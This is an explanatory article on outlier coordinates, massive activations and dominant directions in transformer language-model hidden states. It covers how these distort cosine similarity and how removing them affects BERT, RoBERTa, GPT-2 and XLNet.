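# Dominant directions and high-magnitude neurons in transformer language models: what they encode and when they hide meaning

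## Hidden states, and what makes a direction dominant

After each layer, a transformer language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. The list's length, d, is fixed for each model. It is 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A hidden state is also a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. In many models, a few of the d entries, or a few directions in the space, take far larger values than the rest or vary far more from token to token. Simple measurements on the vectors then mostly reflect those few directions, even when the vectors contain much other information.

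Researchers use several names for this, and the names do not all refer to the same thing. Telling their meanings apart requires some knowledge of how the numbers come about.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

The model starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector of length d per vocabulary entry. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, write the update as

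h ← h + F(h)

where h is the hidden state and F is whatever the layer computes. All layers add to the same running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes positive weights, summing to 1, over the tokens in view (in a text-generating model, the token itself and the ones before it). It then adds the weighted sum of those tokens' transformed vectors to the residual stream. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get several thousand intermediate numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to length d. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix has one column per neuron, so a neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same direction, by an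 amount that depends on the input.

Repeated addition lets the numbers grow, so the model also has normalization layers. Most recent models apply one to the input of each block; BERT, Google's 2018 model, applies it after the addition. GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm. For coordinate j,

LayerNorm(h)ⱼ = γⱼ · (hⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d entries of this one vector, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γⱼ and βⱼ are learned numbers for each coordinate. Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the offset:

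RMSNorm(h)ⱼ = γⱼ · hⱼ / √((1/d) Σₖ hₖ² + ε)

Both formulas divide every coordinate by the same denominator, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. Take a vector with 1,000 entries, of which 999 have size 1 and one has size 100. Its root mean square is about 3.3, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries from 1 to 0.3. Qiu and colleagues argue that large coordinates exist for this purpose, and call the effect outlier-driven rescaling. One piece of evidence is that the learned weight γ for such a coordinate is often tiny, 0.006 in one example against an average near 1. The coordinate therefore enlarges the denominator but is nearly removed from the vector that the next block receives.

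After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The dot product of each row with the normalized hidden state is that entry's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Coordinates, tokens, directions and neurons

An *outlier dimension* is one coordinate of the hidden state that has extreme values or variance across most tokens, regardless of the text. A *massive activation* is an extreme value in a few coordinates of a few tokens, usually the first token of the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within a single layer. A *top principal component* is a direction along which a sample of hidden states varies most, and it may not align with any one coordinate. A *neuron with large activations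 or weights* is inside a feed-forward block, outside the residual stream, and changes the hidden state only along the direction of its output weights.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions often occur together, which is why people confuse them. Qiu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of four large open models and found most of the possible combinations of the two. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 on the first token, so both hold massive activations. Coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens, which makes it an outlier dimension too. DeepSeek-V3 also has both phenomena. Qwen3-Next has an outlier dimension without massive activations. Its coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all others across tokens, but the largest value in the residual stream is only 38.5.

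Findings conflict on the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Qiu and colleagues report that its outlier dimensions persist while its massive activations are gone. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tracked the length of the first token's vector layer by layer and found massive activations. Qiu and colleagues averaged their plots over all layers, which would dilute a spike but would hardly erase one a thousand times the usual size, so the conflict remains unresolved.

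Outlier dimensions and principal components can also fail to coincide for a different reason. Suppose a coordinate equals 50 on every token. It is an outlier by size and pulls all hidden states toward a common direction, but its variance is zero, so it contributes to no principal component. Now suppose the hidden states of a model with d = 4,096 vary strongly along the direction that weights all coordinates equally. Moving 64 units along that direction changes each coordinate by only 1, because 64 divided by √4,096 is 1. This direction could easily be the top principal component, yet someone inspecting the coordinates one by one would see nothing unusual.

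A neuron can fire very strongly and still barely change the hidden state if its output column is short. A dominant direction can also come from hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little to it. In the SwiGLU blocks that most recent models use, Qiu and colleagues trace outliers to the product of two intermediate vectors, which the output matrix then amplifies, so both the neuron's activation and its output weights contribute. Confusingly, some researchers, including Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream.

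### Measuring similarity, spread and content

The usual way to compare two hidden states a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The dot product in its numerator is a sum over coordinates, so a coordinate with very large entries can determine the result.

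In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to right angles. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, unrelated words would therefore have a cosine similarity near 0. Instead, hidden states generally point in similar directions, a tendency called anisotropy. Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual Are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) was the first to measure it in contextual models, where a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. The study measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and an older network called ELMo. The average was above zero in almost every layer. This makes individual scores hard to interpret, because a similarity of 0.9 between "cat" and "dog" means little in a layer where "cat" and "invoice" also get 0.9.

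A second yardstick for anisotropy uses the whole set of vectors at once. Stack the hidden states of a text as the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, whose squares add up to the total squared length of all the rows. The ratio

p₁ = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

is the share of that total lying along the single best direction. A value near 1 means that the vectors nearly fall on one line through the origin.

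Principal component analysis is similar but first subtracts the average vector. The principal components u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors of the centred vectors' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … give the variance along each. Two common summaries of how the variance is spread are the number of components needed to reach, say, 90% of it and the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ². This ratio equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if the variance is the same along every direction.

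None of these quantities measures what information the vectors contain. For that, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the word, such as plural or past tense, from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained such probes on every layer of 25 models. Their linear probe has the closed form

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

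where X holds the training vectors, Y the correct labels, and λ is here a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Predictions for new vectors are XW. As a guard against probes that merely memorize words, they also trained each probe on random labels, one per word form, and subtracted that accuracy.

In their results, a single principal component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yet a linear probe on that layer identified the inflection of English words correctly 95.9% of the time, choosing among eight categories, the most common of which covered 36% of the words. Accuracy was 97.4% in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where no component accounts for nearly as much of the variance. The Qwen probe was 59 percentage points more accurate on the real labels than on random ones, so fitting arbitrary labels does not explain its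 accuracy. A probe can put large weights on directions with little variance, whereas cosine similarity uses the coordinates without reweighting them. Similarity scores may therefore fail to reflect grammatical information that is in the vectors, which is the simplest form of masking.

### How strong the dominance is

Li and Subramani also counted how many principal components it takes to reach given shares of the variance. The table shows some of their counts.

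| Model | d | Middle layer: 50% / 90% of variance | Last layer: 50% / 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 / 451 | 88 / 446 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 / 1 | 118 / 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
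| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |

The models differ sharply on these figures. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia (a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI), variance concentrates in one or two directions in the middle of the network and spreads out again by the end, though hardly at all in GPT-2 Small. Llama and OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, need hundreds of components to account for half the variance in the middle layer and thousands for 90%. The concentration coincides with very large entries in the hidden states. Values reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

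*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that seem hard to reconcile with these. In the last layer, variance was far from collapsed onto one direction. The single coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five together held about 19%. But in the middle layers of all eight models, including Llama-3-8B, the participation ratio fell to its lowest possible value, meaning nearly all the variance lay along one direction. By contrast, Li and Subramani needed 240 components to account for half the variance at the same depth of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

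Part of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. If one coordinate holds 9% of the variance, the top principal component holds at least that much and possibly much more, because no coordinate has more variance than the top component. The layer also matters, because a figure from the last layer misses much of the effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector is over 1,000 times as long as the others in the middle of the network, and that the ratio drops below 10 in roughly the last 15% of the layers, mostly because the other tokens' vectors grow.

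The rest of the gap probably comes from which tokens each team sampled. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all tokens from the opening stretches of 100 instruction-style texts, including the first tokens. Li and Subramani kept only the vectors of selected words, which in English were the nouns, verbs and adjectives. By default, a Llama model receives a special start marker before the text. That marker carries the massive activation, and sampling by word never selects it. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 get no such marker by default, so a sentence's first word occupies the first position, and its vector enters the sample whenever the word is a noun, verb or adjective. Neither team tested this explanation, and the models also differ in architecture, but the explanation fits the largest values that Li and Subramani recorded.

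A result by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues shows how much one token can do. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the summed squared lengths of all the others. By definition σ₁² is the largest total squared length that the rows of X can have along any one direction. Try the direction of the first token itself. The first token contributes M, and the others contribute αR, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely they align with it. The best direction does at least as well as this one, so

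p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first token's vector is orthogonal to the other 99. If the first vector is ten times as long as each of the others, one direction holds at least 50% of the total squared length. At a thousand times the length, it holds 99.99%. This figure does not reflect how diverse the other tokens are.

To test this, the same team deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B, so that the token's massive activation never formed. An entropy measure of how widely the vectors spread then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 through the middle layers, where it normally falls to 0.02. This is good evidence that the collapse in this model comes from one token. The collapse depends on that token's size relative to the others. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the same imbalance develops because those of the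 ordinary tokens shrink.

Centring subtracts the average vector from every token's vector. This removes an outlier value that is constant across tokens, so an uncentred measure such as p₁ registers it and principal component analysis does not. Centring has almost no effect on a spike that occurs on one token in a hundred, because 99% of the spike's squared length remains. If the vectors of 100 sampled tokens typically lie about 100 units from their average, adding a value of 8,000 to one coordinate of one token makes that spike account for more than 98% of the centred variance.

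Sample size and choice of text also shift the figures. When Chakraborty and colleagues ranked their models by participation ratio using only 10 texts, the ranking was almost uncorrelated with the one from 1,000 texts (a rank correlation of 0.05). With 100 texts the two rankings agreed almost perfectly, but the ratio itself still differed by up to a factor of three between text collections. They also capped the values in the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean, and the ranking did not change. This is a fairly gentle test, since capping barely alters a coordinate that varies a lot without extreme spikes. A variance share means little unless the layer, token sample and centering are reported with it.

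### Removing a direction, after the model has run or while it runs

To find out what a dominant direction does, researchers take it away and see what changes. There are three common ways to do so. *Zeroing* sets a coordinate to 0. *Mean replacement* sets it to its average over a large sample, which erases the differences between tokens but keeps the usual level. *Projection* works for any direction u of length 1 and subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

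h′ = h − (h·u) u

The result is orthogonal to u. Zeroing coordinate j is the special case where u points along that coordinate. Removing several principal components means subtracting the projection onto each in turn, usually after centering.

Where the removal takes place matters more than the method. In *readout removal*, the model runs as normal, and the researcher edits the finished vectors before comparing them or training a probe on them. The edit doesn't change the model's computation. It affects only how well the remaining coordinates represent what the researcher wants to study.

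*In-model ablation* edits the vector during the run, so every later layer works with the altered version. In the earlier example of a vector with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 100, zeroing the large entry lowers the vector's root mean square from 3.3 to 1, so RMSNorm makes every other entry more than three times as large as it would have been. The next block then receives an input on a scale that may never have occurred in training, even though the edit changed one coordinate in a thousand and that coordinate may have carried no information about the text. Mean replacement avoids most of this if the coordinate is always near 100. It does not help with a massive activation, because the average over all tokens is far from the value on the first token.

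In-model ablation of a direction can therefore lower performance even if the direction does not encode meaning, and readout removal can improve similarity scores even if the model needs the direction. For example, a direction can distort document rankings based on cosine similarity while the next layer still uses it. Evaluating a dominant direction requires evidence of what it encodes, which measurements it distorts, and how removing it affects both the finished vectors and the running model.

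## Outlier coordinates in BERT and GPT-2: distorted similarity scores and damaged models

In 2018, Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath reported that static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context, share a large average vector and have a few dominant directions. They proposed removing both before comparing words. Over the next four years, researchers found a more extreme pattern in BERT, GPT-2 and related transformers. In some layers, one to three of the 768 coordinates accounted for nearly all of the similarity between two random words. Some teams got better similarity scores by removing these coordinates from finished vectors, but the models broke when other teams removed them during the forward pass.

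### How one coordinate can determine a cosine

For two vectors x and y with d coordinates, the numerator of the cosine is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. Dividing each product by the denominator gives the contribution of coordinate i:

cᵢ = xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

All the terms have the same denominator, so the contributions c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d add up to exactly the cosine.

The vectors x = (10, 1, 0, 1) and y = (10, −1, 1, 0) each have a squared length of 102, so the denominator of their cosine is also 102. The first coordinate contributes 100/102, or 0.98, and the second contributes −1/102, or −0.01, for a cosine of 0.97. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Their dot product is −1 and their squared lengths are 2, so their cosine is −0.5, and two vectors that seemed nearly parallel now point away from each other. The change is this large because deleting the coordinate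 also shrinks the denominator from 102 to 2, which multiplies the second coordinate's contribution by 51.

A large coordinate distorts similarity scores more when it varies between vectors. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 in every vector and the rest of each vector has a squared length of 2. The cosine of any pair is then (100 + r)/102, where r is the dot product of the remaining parts and lies between −2 and 2. Every score falls between 0.96 and 1, which makes the raw numbers nearly useless, but the pairs keep the order they would have without the coordinate. Now suppose the first coordinate is 10 in some vectors and −10 in others. Scores are close to 1 when the signs match and close to −1 when they differ. Pairs with matching signs therefore always score higher than pairs with different signs, whatever the remaining coordinates are, so the ranking is wrong as well.

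### Which coordinates dominate, and by how much

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) applied this breakdown to BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT from Facebook) and XLNet (a model that learns to predict words in varying orders). All four have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and averaged each coordinate's contribution over the pairs. A coordinate's share is its average contribution divided by the average cosine. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

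The table shows the layer of each model with the highest average cosine, and two static embeddings with 300 coordinates for comparison.

| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
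| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In XLNet, the extreme case, coordinate 667 of the last layer averages 180. The other 767 coordinates average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other coordinates typically add up to about 460.

After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states, that average was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested. Most of the anisotropy that Ethayarajh measured in 2019 therefore comes from a few coordinates, and the hidden states are spread fairly evenly in the rest of the space.

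A high average cosine can be harmless if a constant coordinate compresses the scores without reordering them. To test for this, the two researchers removed the top coordinate, recomputed the cosines, and measured how well the new values predicted the old ones. The squared correlation r² ranges from 0, if none of the pattern of similarities survives the removal, to 1, if all of it does. For both static embeddings it stayed above 0.98, but it dropped to 0.05 in layer 11 of BERT and to 0.03 in the last layer of XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer it was still 0.82 after one removal, but only 0.23 after three. (The published values for three and five removals match to the third decimal in every transformer layer, so one column is probably a copy of the other.) In these late layers, the cosine mostly reflects variation in one to three coordinates, and pairs that look similar in the full space often stop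 looking similar once those coordinates are removed.

These coordinates respond to rather trivial features of the text. In all four models, they took distinctive values on full stops, on the first token of the input, or on both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different inputs had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. Sentence similarity scores computed from these vectors could easily reflect punctuation rather than meaning.

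### Correcting the scores

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections, all of which leave the model untouched. *Standardization* takes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each coordinate over a large sample of tokens and replaces xᵢ with

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Every coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no coordinate outweighs the others by scale alone.

*All-but-the-top* is Mu and Viswanath's method from 2018. It subtracts the mean vector μ and then the projections onto the first D principal components u₁, …, u_D:

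x′ = x − μ − Σₖ (uₖ·(x − μ)) uₖ

Mu and Viswanath suggested setting D to about d/100, which gives 7 for a model with 768 coordinates. Unlike standardization, this method deletes the chosen directions completely, along with anything useful they contain.

*Rank correlation* replaces each entry of a vector with its rank within that vector, then correlates the ranks of two vectors. The largest of 768 entries gets rank 768 whether its value is 10 or 1,000, so a single coordinate can contribute at most about 0.4% of a perfect score. A rank is at most 383.5 away from the average rank, and 383.5² is about 0.4% of the sum of the squared distances for all 768 ranks. This method needs no statistics from a larger sample.

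The researchers tested the corrections on four collections of human word-similarity ratings, with 4,577 word pairs in total. For each word, they averaged the hidden states from 200 to 500 sentences to get one vector. They then checked how well the similarities of these vectors agreed with the ratings:

- Standardization helped most consistently, improving agreement in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers.
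- All-but-the-top generally helped, but agreement stayed poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's last layer, no choice of D made a significant difference.
- Rank correlation improved agreement in every layer of every model, though often by less than the other two methods.
- Subtracting the mean alone also helped substantially, except in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

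The exceptions for mean subtraction fit the arithmetic above. Subtracting the mean sets a coordinate to 0 if it is 10 in every vector, but does nothing if it is 10 in half of the vectors and −10 in the other half, because its mean is already 0. Dividing the second coordinate by its standard deviation shrinks its values to 1 and −1. Timkey and van Schijndel found exceptionally high variance in the dominant coordinates of those two layers.

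After standardization, similarities in the late layers also matched human ratings about as well as those in the middle layers, or better. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had reported in 2020 that similarities in the last layers of these models had little or no correlation with human ratings. The late layers' vectors did contain information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had masked it. The test used each word's meaning averaged over many contexts, so it doesn't show whether the meaning in a particular sentence is preserved equally well.

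Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, tested words and sentences in context after setting the outlier coordinates of finished BERT and RoBERTa vectors to zero, which they called clipping. In a task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. These small gains are weak evidence because they chose the best layer and cutoff for each condition using the same sentence pairs that they scored. The gains on sentence similarity were more convincing. Clipped vectors agreed better with human ratings on all seven datasets, and BERT's correlation on STS-B, a standard benchmark of rated sentence pairs, rose from 0.59 to 0.63. However, averages of static GloVe vectors still beat both clipped models on four of the seven datasets, so the outliers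 explain only part of why raw BERT vectors compare sentences poorly. Later researchers built more elaborate filters for sentence vectors.

When Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors, clipping changed accuracy by half a point or less on three sentiment tasks. Like the linear probes in the previous section, such a classifier can reweight the coordinates.

### How general the distortion is

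Two later checks suggest that standardization matters less for some comparisons than the 2021 results might imply. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) compared noun compounds such as "eager beaver" with synonyms, misleading literal paraphrases and random replacements, in otherwise matched English and Portuguese sentences. The rank correlation between similarity scores before and after standardization was mostly 0.86 to 0.98. The lowest was 0.65, for Meta's LLaMA2 on English sentences that gave little context.

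These figures measure how much standardization reorders the scores, not which version agrees better with human judgment. They are far from the r² of 0.05 in BERT's layer 11, and the choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. Random tokens from Wikipedia differ in position and type, so they also differ in the coordinates that respond to full stops and first tokens. Two sentences that are identical except for one compound should have similar values in those coordinates, which is close to the harmless case of a constant coordinate.

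Raw similarity scores can mislead even if their order is right. For "Dutch courage", BERT gave the synonym a similarity of 0.94 and a random replacement 0.90, while Word2Vec gave 0.63 and 0.41. He et al. therefore proposed a scaled similarity that sets the score of random replacements to zero, although they note that this does not directly address dominant coordinates.

In the other check, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (*Everyone Was Right*, October 2026) studied words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They split each word's average hidden state in a class into a part shared by all uses of the word, a part shared by all words in the class, and a remainder specific to the combination. They then measured each part's share of the total squared length, with and without dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation.

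At the deepest layer of six models, standardization changed the remainder's share by at most 0.004. The class part's share changed by at most 0.002 in the three models trained on small amounts of the kind of language children encounter, but it changed more in the Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 0.124 to 0.086, and the overlap between word and class directions fell from 0.0234 to 0.0055. The main finding of Houghton and colleagues therefore did not depend on standardization, but a study of that overlap would have.

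The changes in this test were probably small for two reasons. The method subtracts the overall mean before measuring anything, so a constant coordinate has no effect. It also uses the deepest layer. In a larger Pythia model, Li and Subramani found that variance concentrates in one direction midway through the network and has spread out again by the deepest layer. The two checks show that the size of the distortion Timkey and van Schijndel measured depends on the layer, the pairs and the quantity being compared, though neither check disproves it. It therefore makes sense to report results both with and without the correction.

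### What happens when the coordinates are zeroed in the model

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identified outlier coordinates from the model's weights. Every BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned scaling factor γ and bias β for each coordinate. The paper classed a coordinate as an outlier if both values were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers, with looser thresholds for RoBERTa and BERT-large. BERT-base had two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

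Setting a coordinate's γ and β to zero makes the layer output 0 at that coordinate for every token. Doing this in 12 layers changes 24 parameters per coordinate, so disabling both coordinates changes 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters. The team then measured the model's loss on hidden words in Wikipedia text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct word. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

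| Model | Numbers zeroed | Intact | Random coordinates disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

For BERT-base, the rise from 2.30 to 4.53 means the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 10% to about 1%. RoBERTa's output became nonsense. Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with some words hidden, the model correctly restored "comedy, action, and horror" both when intact and with two random coordinates disabled. With the outliers disabled, it wrote "dinner" in place of "action" and garbled words that weren't hidden.

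Disabling both coordinates also lowered the scores of BERT-base models that Kovaleva and colleagues had fine-tuned on tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The score on STS-B fell by 44.1 points from 88.8, and the score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, fell by 32.3 points from 56.8. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, fell by 27.9 points from 84.1. Disabling random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points. The two outliers mainly affected different tasks. Disabling 308 alone lowered the STS-B score by 23.4 points and the CoLA score by 2.2, while disabling 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

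To test whether any set of very large parameters would do this much damage, the team zeroed the 24 largest scaling factors in the model, wherever they occurred, together with their biases. The loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases and their scaling factors raised it to 3.42. The team concluded that the damage comes from disabling the same position in every layer as well as from the size of the parameters. However, the bias control is not independent of the outliers. Coordinate 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the 12 layers, so this control probably disabled many of the same parameters.

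When the team disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, so that BERT could adapt, the model avoided most of the damage and lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points per task. For these tasks, then, BERT can replace most of what the coordinates contribute. This does not show that it can do without them in general, since even a BERT with random initial weights can learn GLUE tasks fairly well.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the fine-tuning experiment with five runs per task. Disabling the two BERT coordinates lowered the average STS-B score from 89.0 to 35.7 and MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%. The STS-B score had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, but the drop was far larger.

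### Why another ablation found little damage

Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed coordinates in running models, and their results seem to contradict these. They zeroed one coordinate i in one of the last four layers ℓ and measured the change in the model's predictions:

I(i, ℓ) = average over inputs s of KL( P(· | s) ‖ P(· | s, with coordinate i of layer ℓ set to 0) )

P is the predicted distribution over words, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, a coordinate's share of the cosine matched its effect on predictions more closely.

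Much of the disagreement comes from how many layers each team edited. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found that disabling coordinates 308 and 381 in BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model, but the loss kept rising as they extended the edit to earlier layers. When they disabled two coordinates throughout XLNet, its loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. They chose those two for the damage that disabling them caused, so the pair may not include the coordinate that dominates XLNet's cosine similarities. Still, the result shows that an edit late in the network can fail to reveal a dependence that builds up over many layers.

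In GPT-2, by contrast, Kovaleva and colleagues found only a small effect even when they edited every layer. Disabling one coordinate raised the loss of a 770-million-parameter model from 3.0 to 3.2. They attribute the small effect to the model's size, but the architecture could also explain it. In BERT, LayerNorm comes after the residual addition, so zeroing its parameters for a coordinate sets that whole coordinate to 0. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at that point, so the researchers instead zeroed the feed-forward block's output weights for the coordinate. The embeddings and attention blocks could still write to it, so the edit only reduced its value. Disabling six coordinates this way still increased GPT-2's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, more than 300-fold.

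### The same two coordinates, removed in two ways

RoBERTa-base allows the most direct comparison, because two teams independently identified the same coordinates, 77 and 588, and tested their removal on STS-B. Luo and colleagues zeroed both in finished vectors, averaged each sentence's vectors, and compared the averages by cosine. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.566 to 0.606. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed both in every layer of a RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned for the task. Its score fell from 89.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Most of the drop came from coordinate 588. Zeroing it alone lowered the score to 19.1, while zeroing 77 alone lowered it to 83.7.

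The fine-tuned model and the raw vectors started with different scores because only the model had been trained on the task, so only the direction of change is comparable. The scores changed in opposite directions because only the second removal altered the input to later layers.

Part of the damage may come from the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues describe, since zeroing a large coordinate makes the next LayerNorm enlarge all the others. None of the teams from 2020 to 2022 checked this by fixing each outlier at its average value instead of zero. Without that test, the drop to 5.4 shows that RoBERTa depends on the two coordinates, but not whether it depends on the information they carry or only on their size.

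### Position, word frequency and attention

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to position. BERT and RoBERTa learn one vector for each position in the input and add it to the word's embedding. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of these position vectors from the fourth position onward, and also the largest entry of every hidden state they examined. In BERT, they found a matching outlier, coordinate 557, only in the vector for the first position, which always holds a special marker. (Coordinate 557 is neither of the two that Kovaleva and colleagues found. The latter noticed that copies of BERT-base from different repositories have their outliers in different places, which may be the reason.)

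The team then trained a linear probe to predict a token's position from its hidden state, and scored each coordinate by the size of its value times its weight in the probe. The outliers scored highest, but this is limited evidence that they encode position, because a coordinate with huge values can score high with a modest weight. The probe also had no constant term, so it could have used a nearly constant coordinate instead.

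In a more direct experiment, they trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed an outlier, this time at coordinate 81. But the model without them could not use word order at all, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other model. It may lack outliers because it barely learned the language.

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the relevant entries of BERT-base's word, segment and position embeddings, and the large values in the later layers remained. A trained BERT therefore does not need the input to supply them, which also counts against a simple version of the position account. Position vectors could still have led the model to develop the outliers during training.

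Puccetti and colleagues proposed word frequency as the explanation instead. The size of BERT's two outlier coordinates on a token correlated with how often that token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers, far higher than for random coordinates, and stayed high when they left out BERT's special markers, which are very frequent. When they disabled the outliers, BERT also filled in common tokens too often and rare ones not often enough.

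The link between frequency and damage is less consistent. For coordinate 381, the correlation with frequency peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also does the most harm. The correlation for coordinate 308 is strong in the first layers, but disabling it hurts word prediction most in the last ones. RoBERTa's two outliers differed in the same way. Frequency might explain the role of one coordinate in each pair, but something else must explain why the models need the other. Researchers later found a clearer connection between particular coordinates and frequent words in the last layers of newer models.

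Attention may link the outliers to the damage. In many BERT attention heads, nearly all tokens attend to the same few tokens, often special markers or punctuation. This pattern is now called an attention sink. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers, the pattern vanished from the tenth layer in the example they plotted. In the intact model, across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with larger outlier values also tended to receive more attention from other tokens. They suggested that BERT performs badly without its outliers because it can no longer focus on the special markers, but they did not test this separately.

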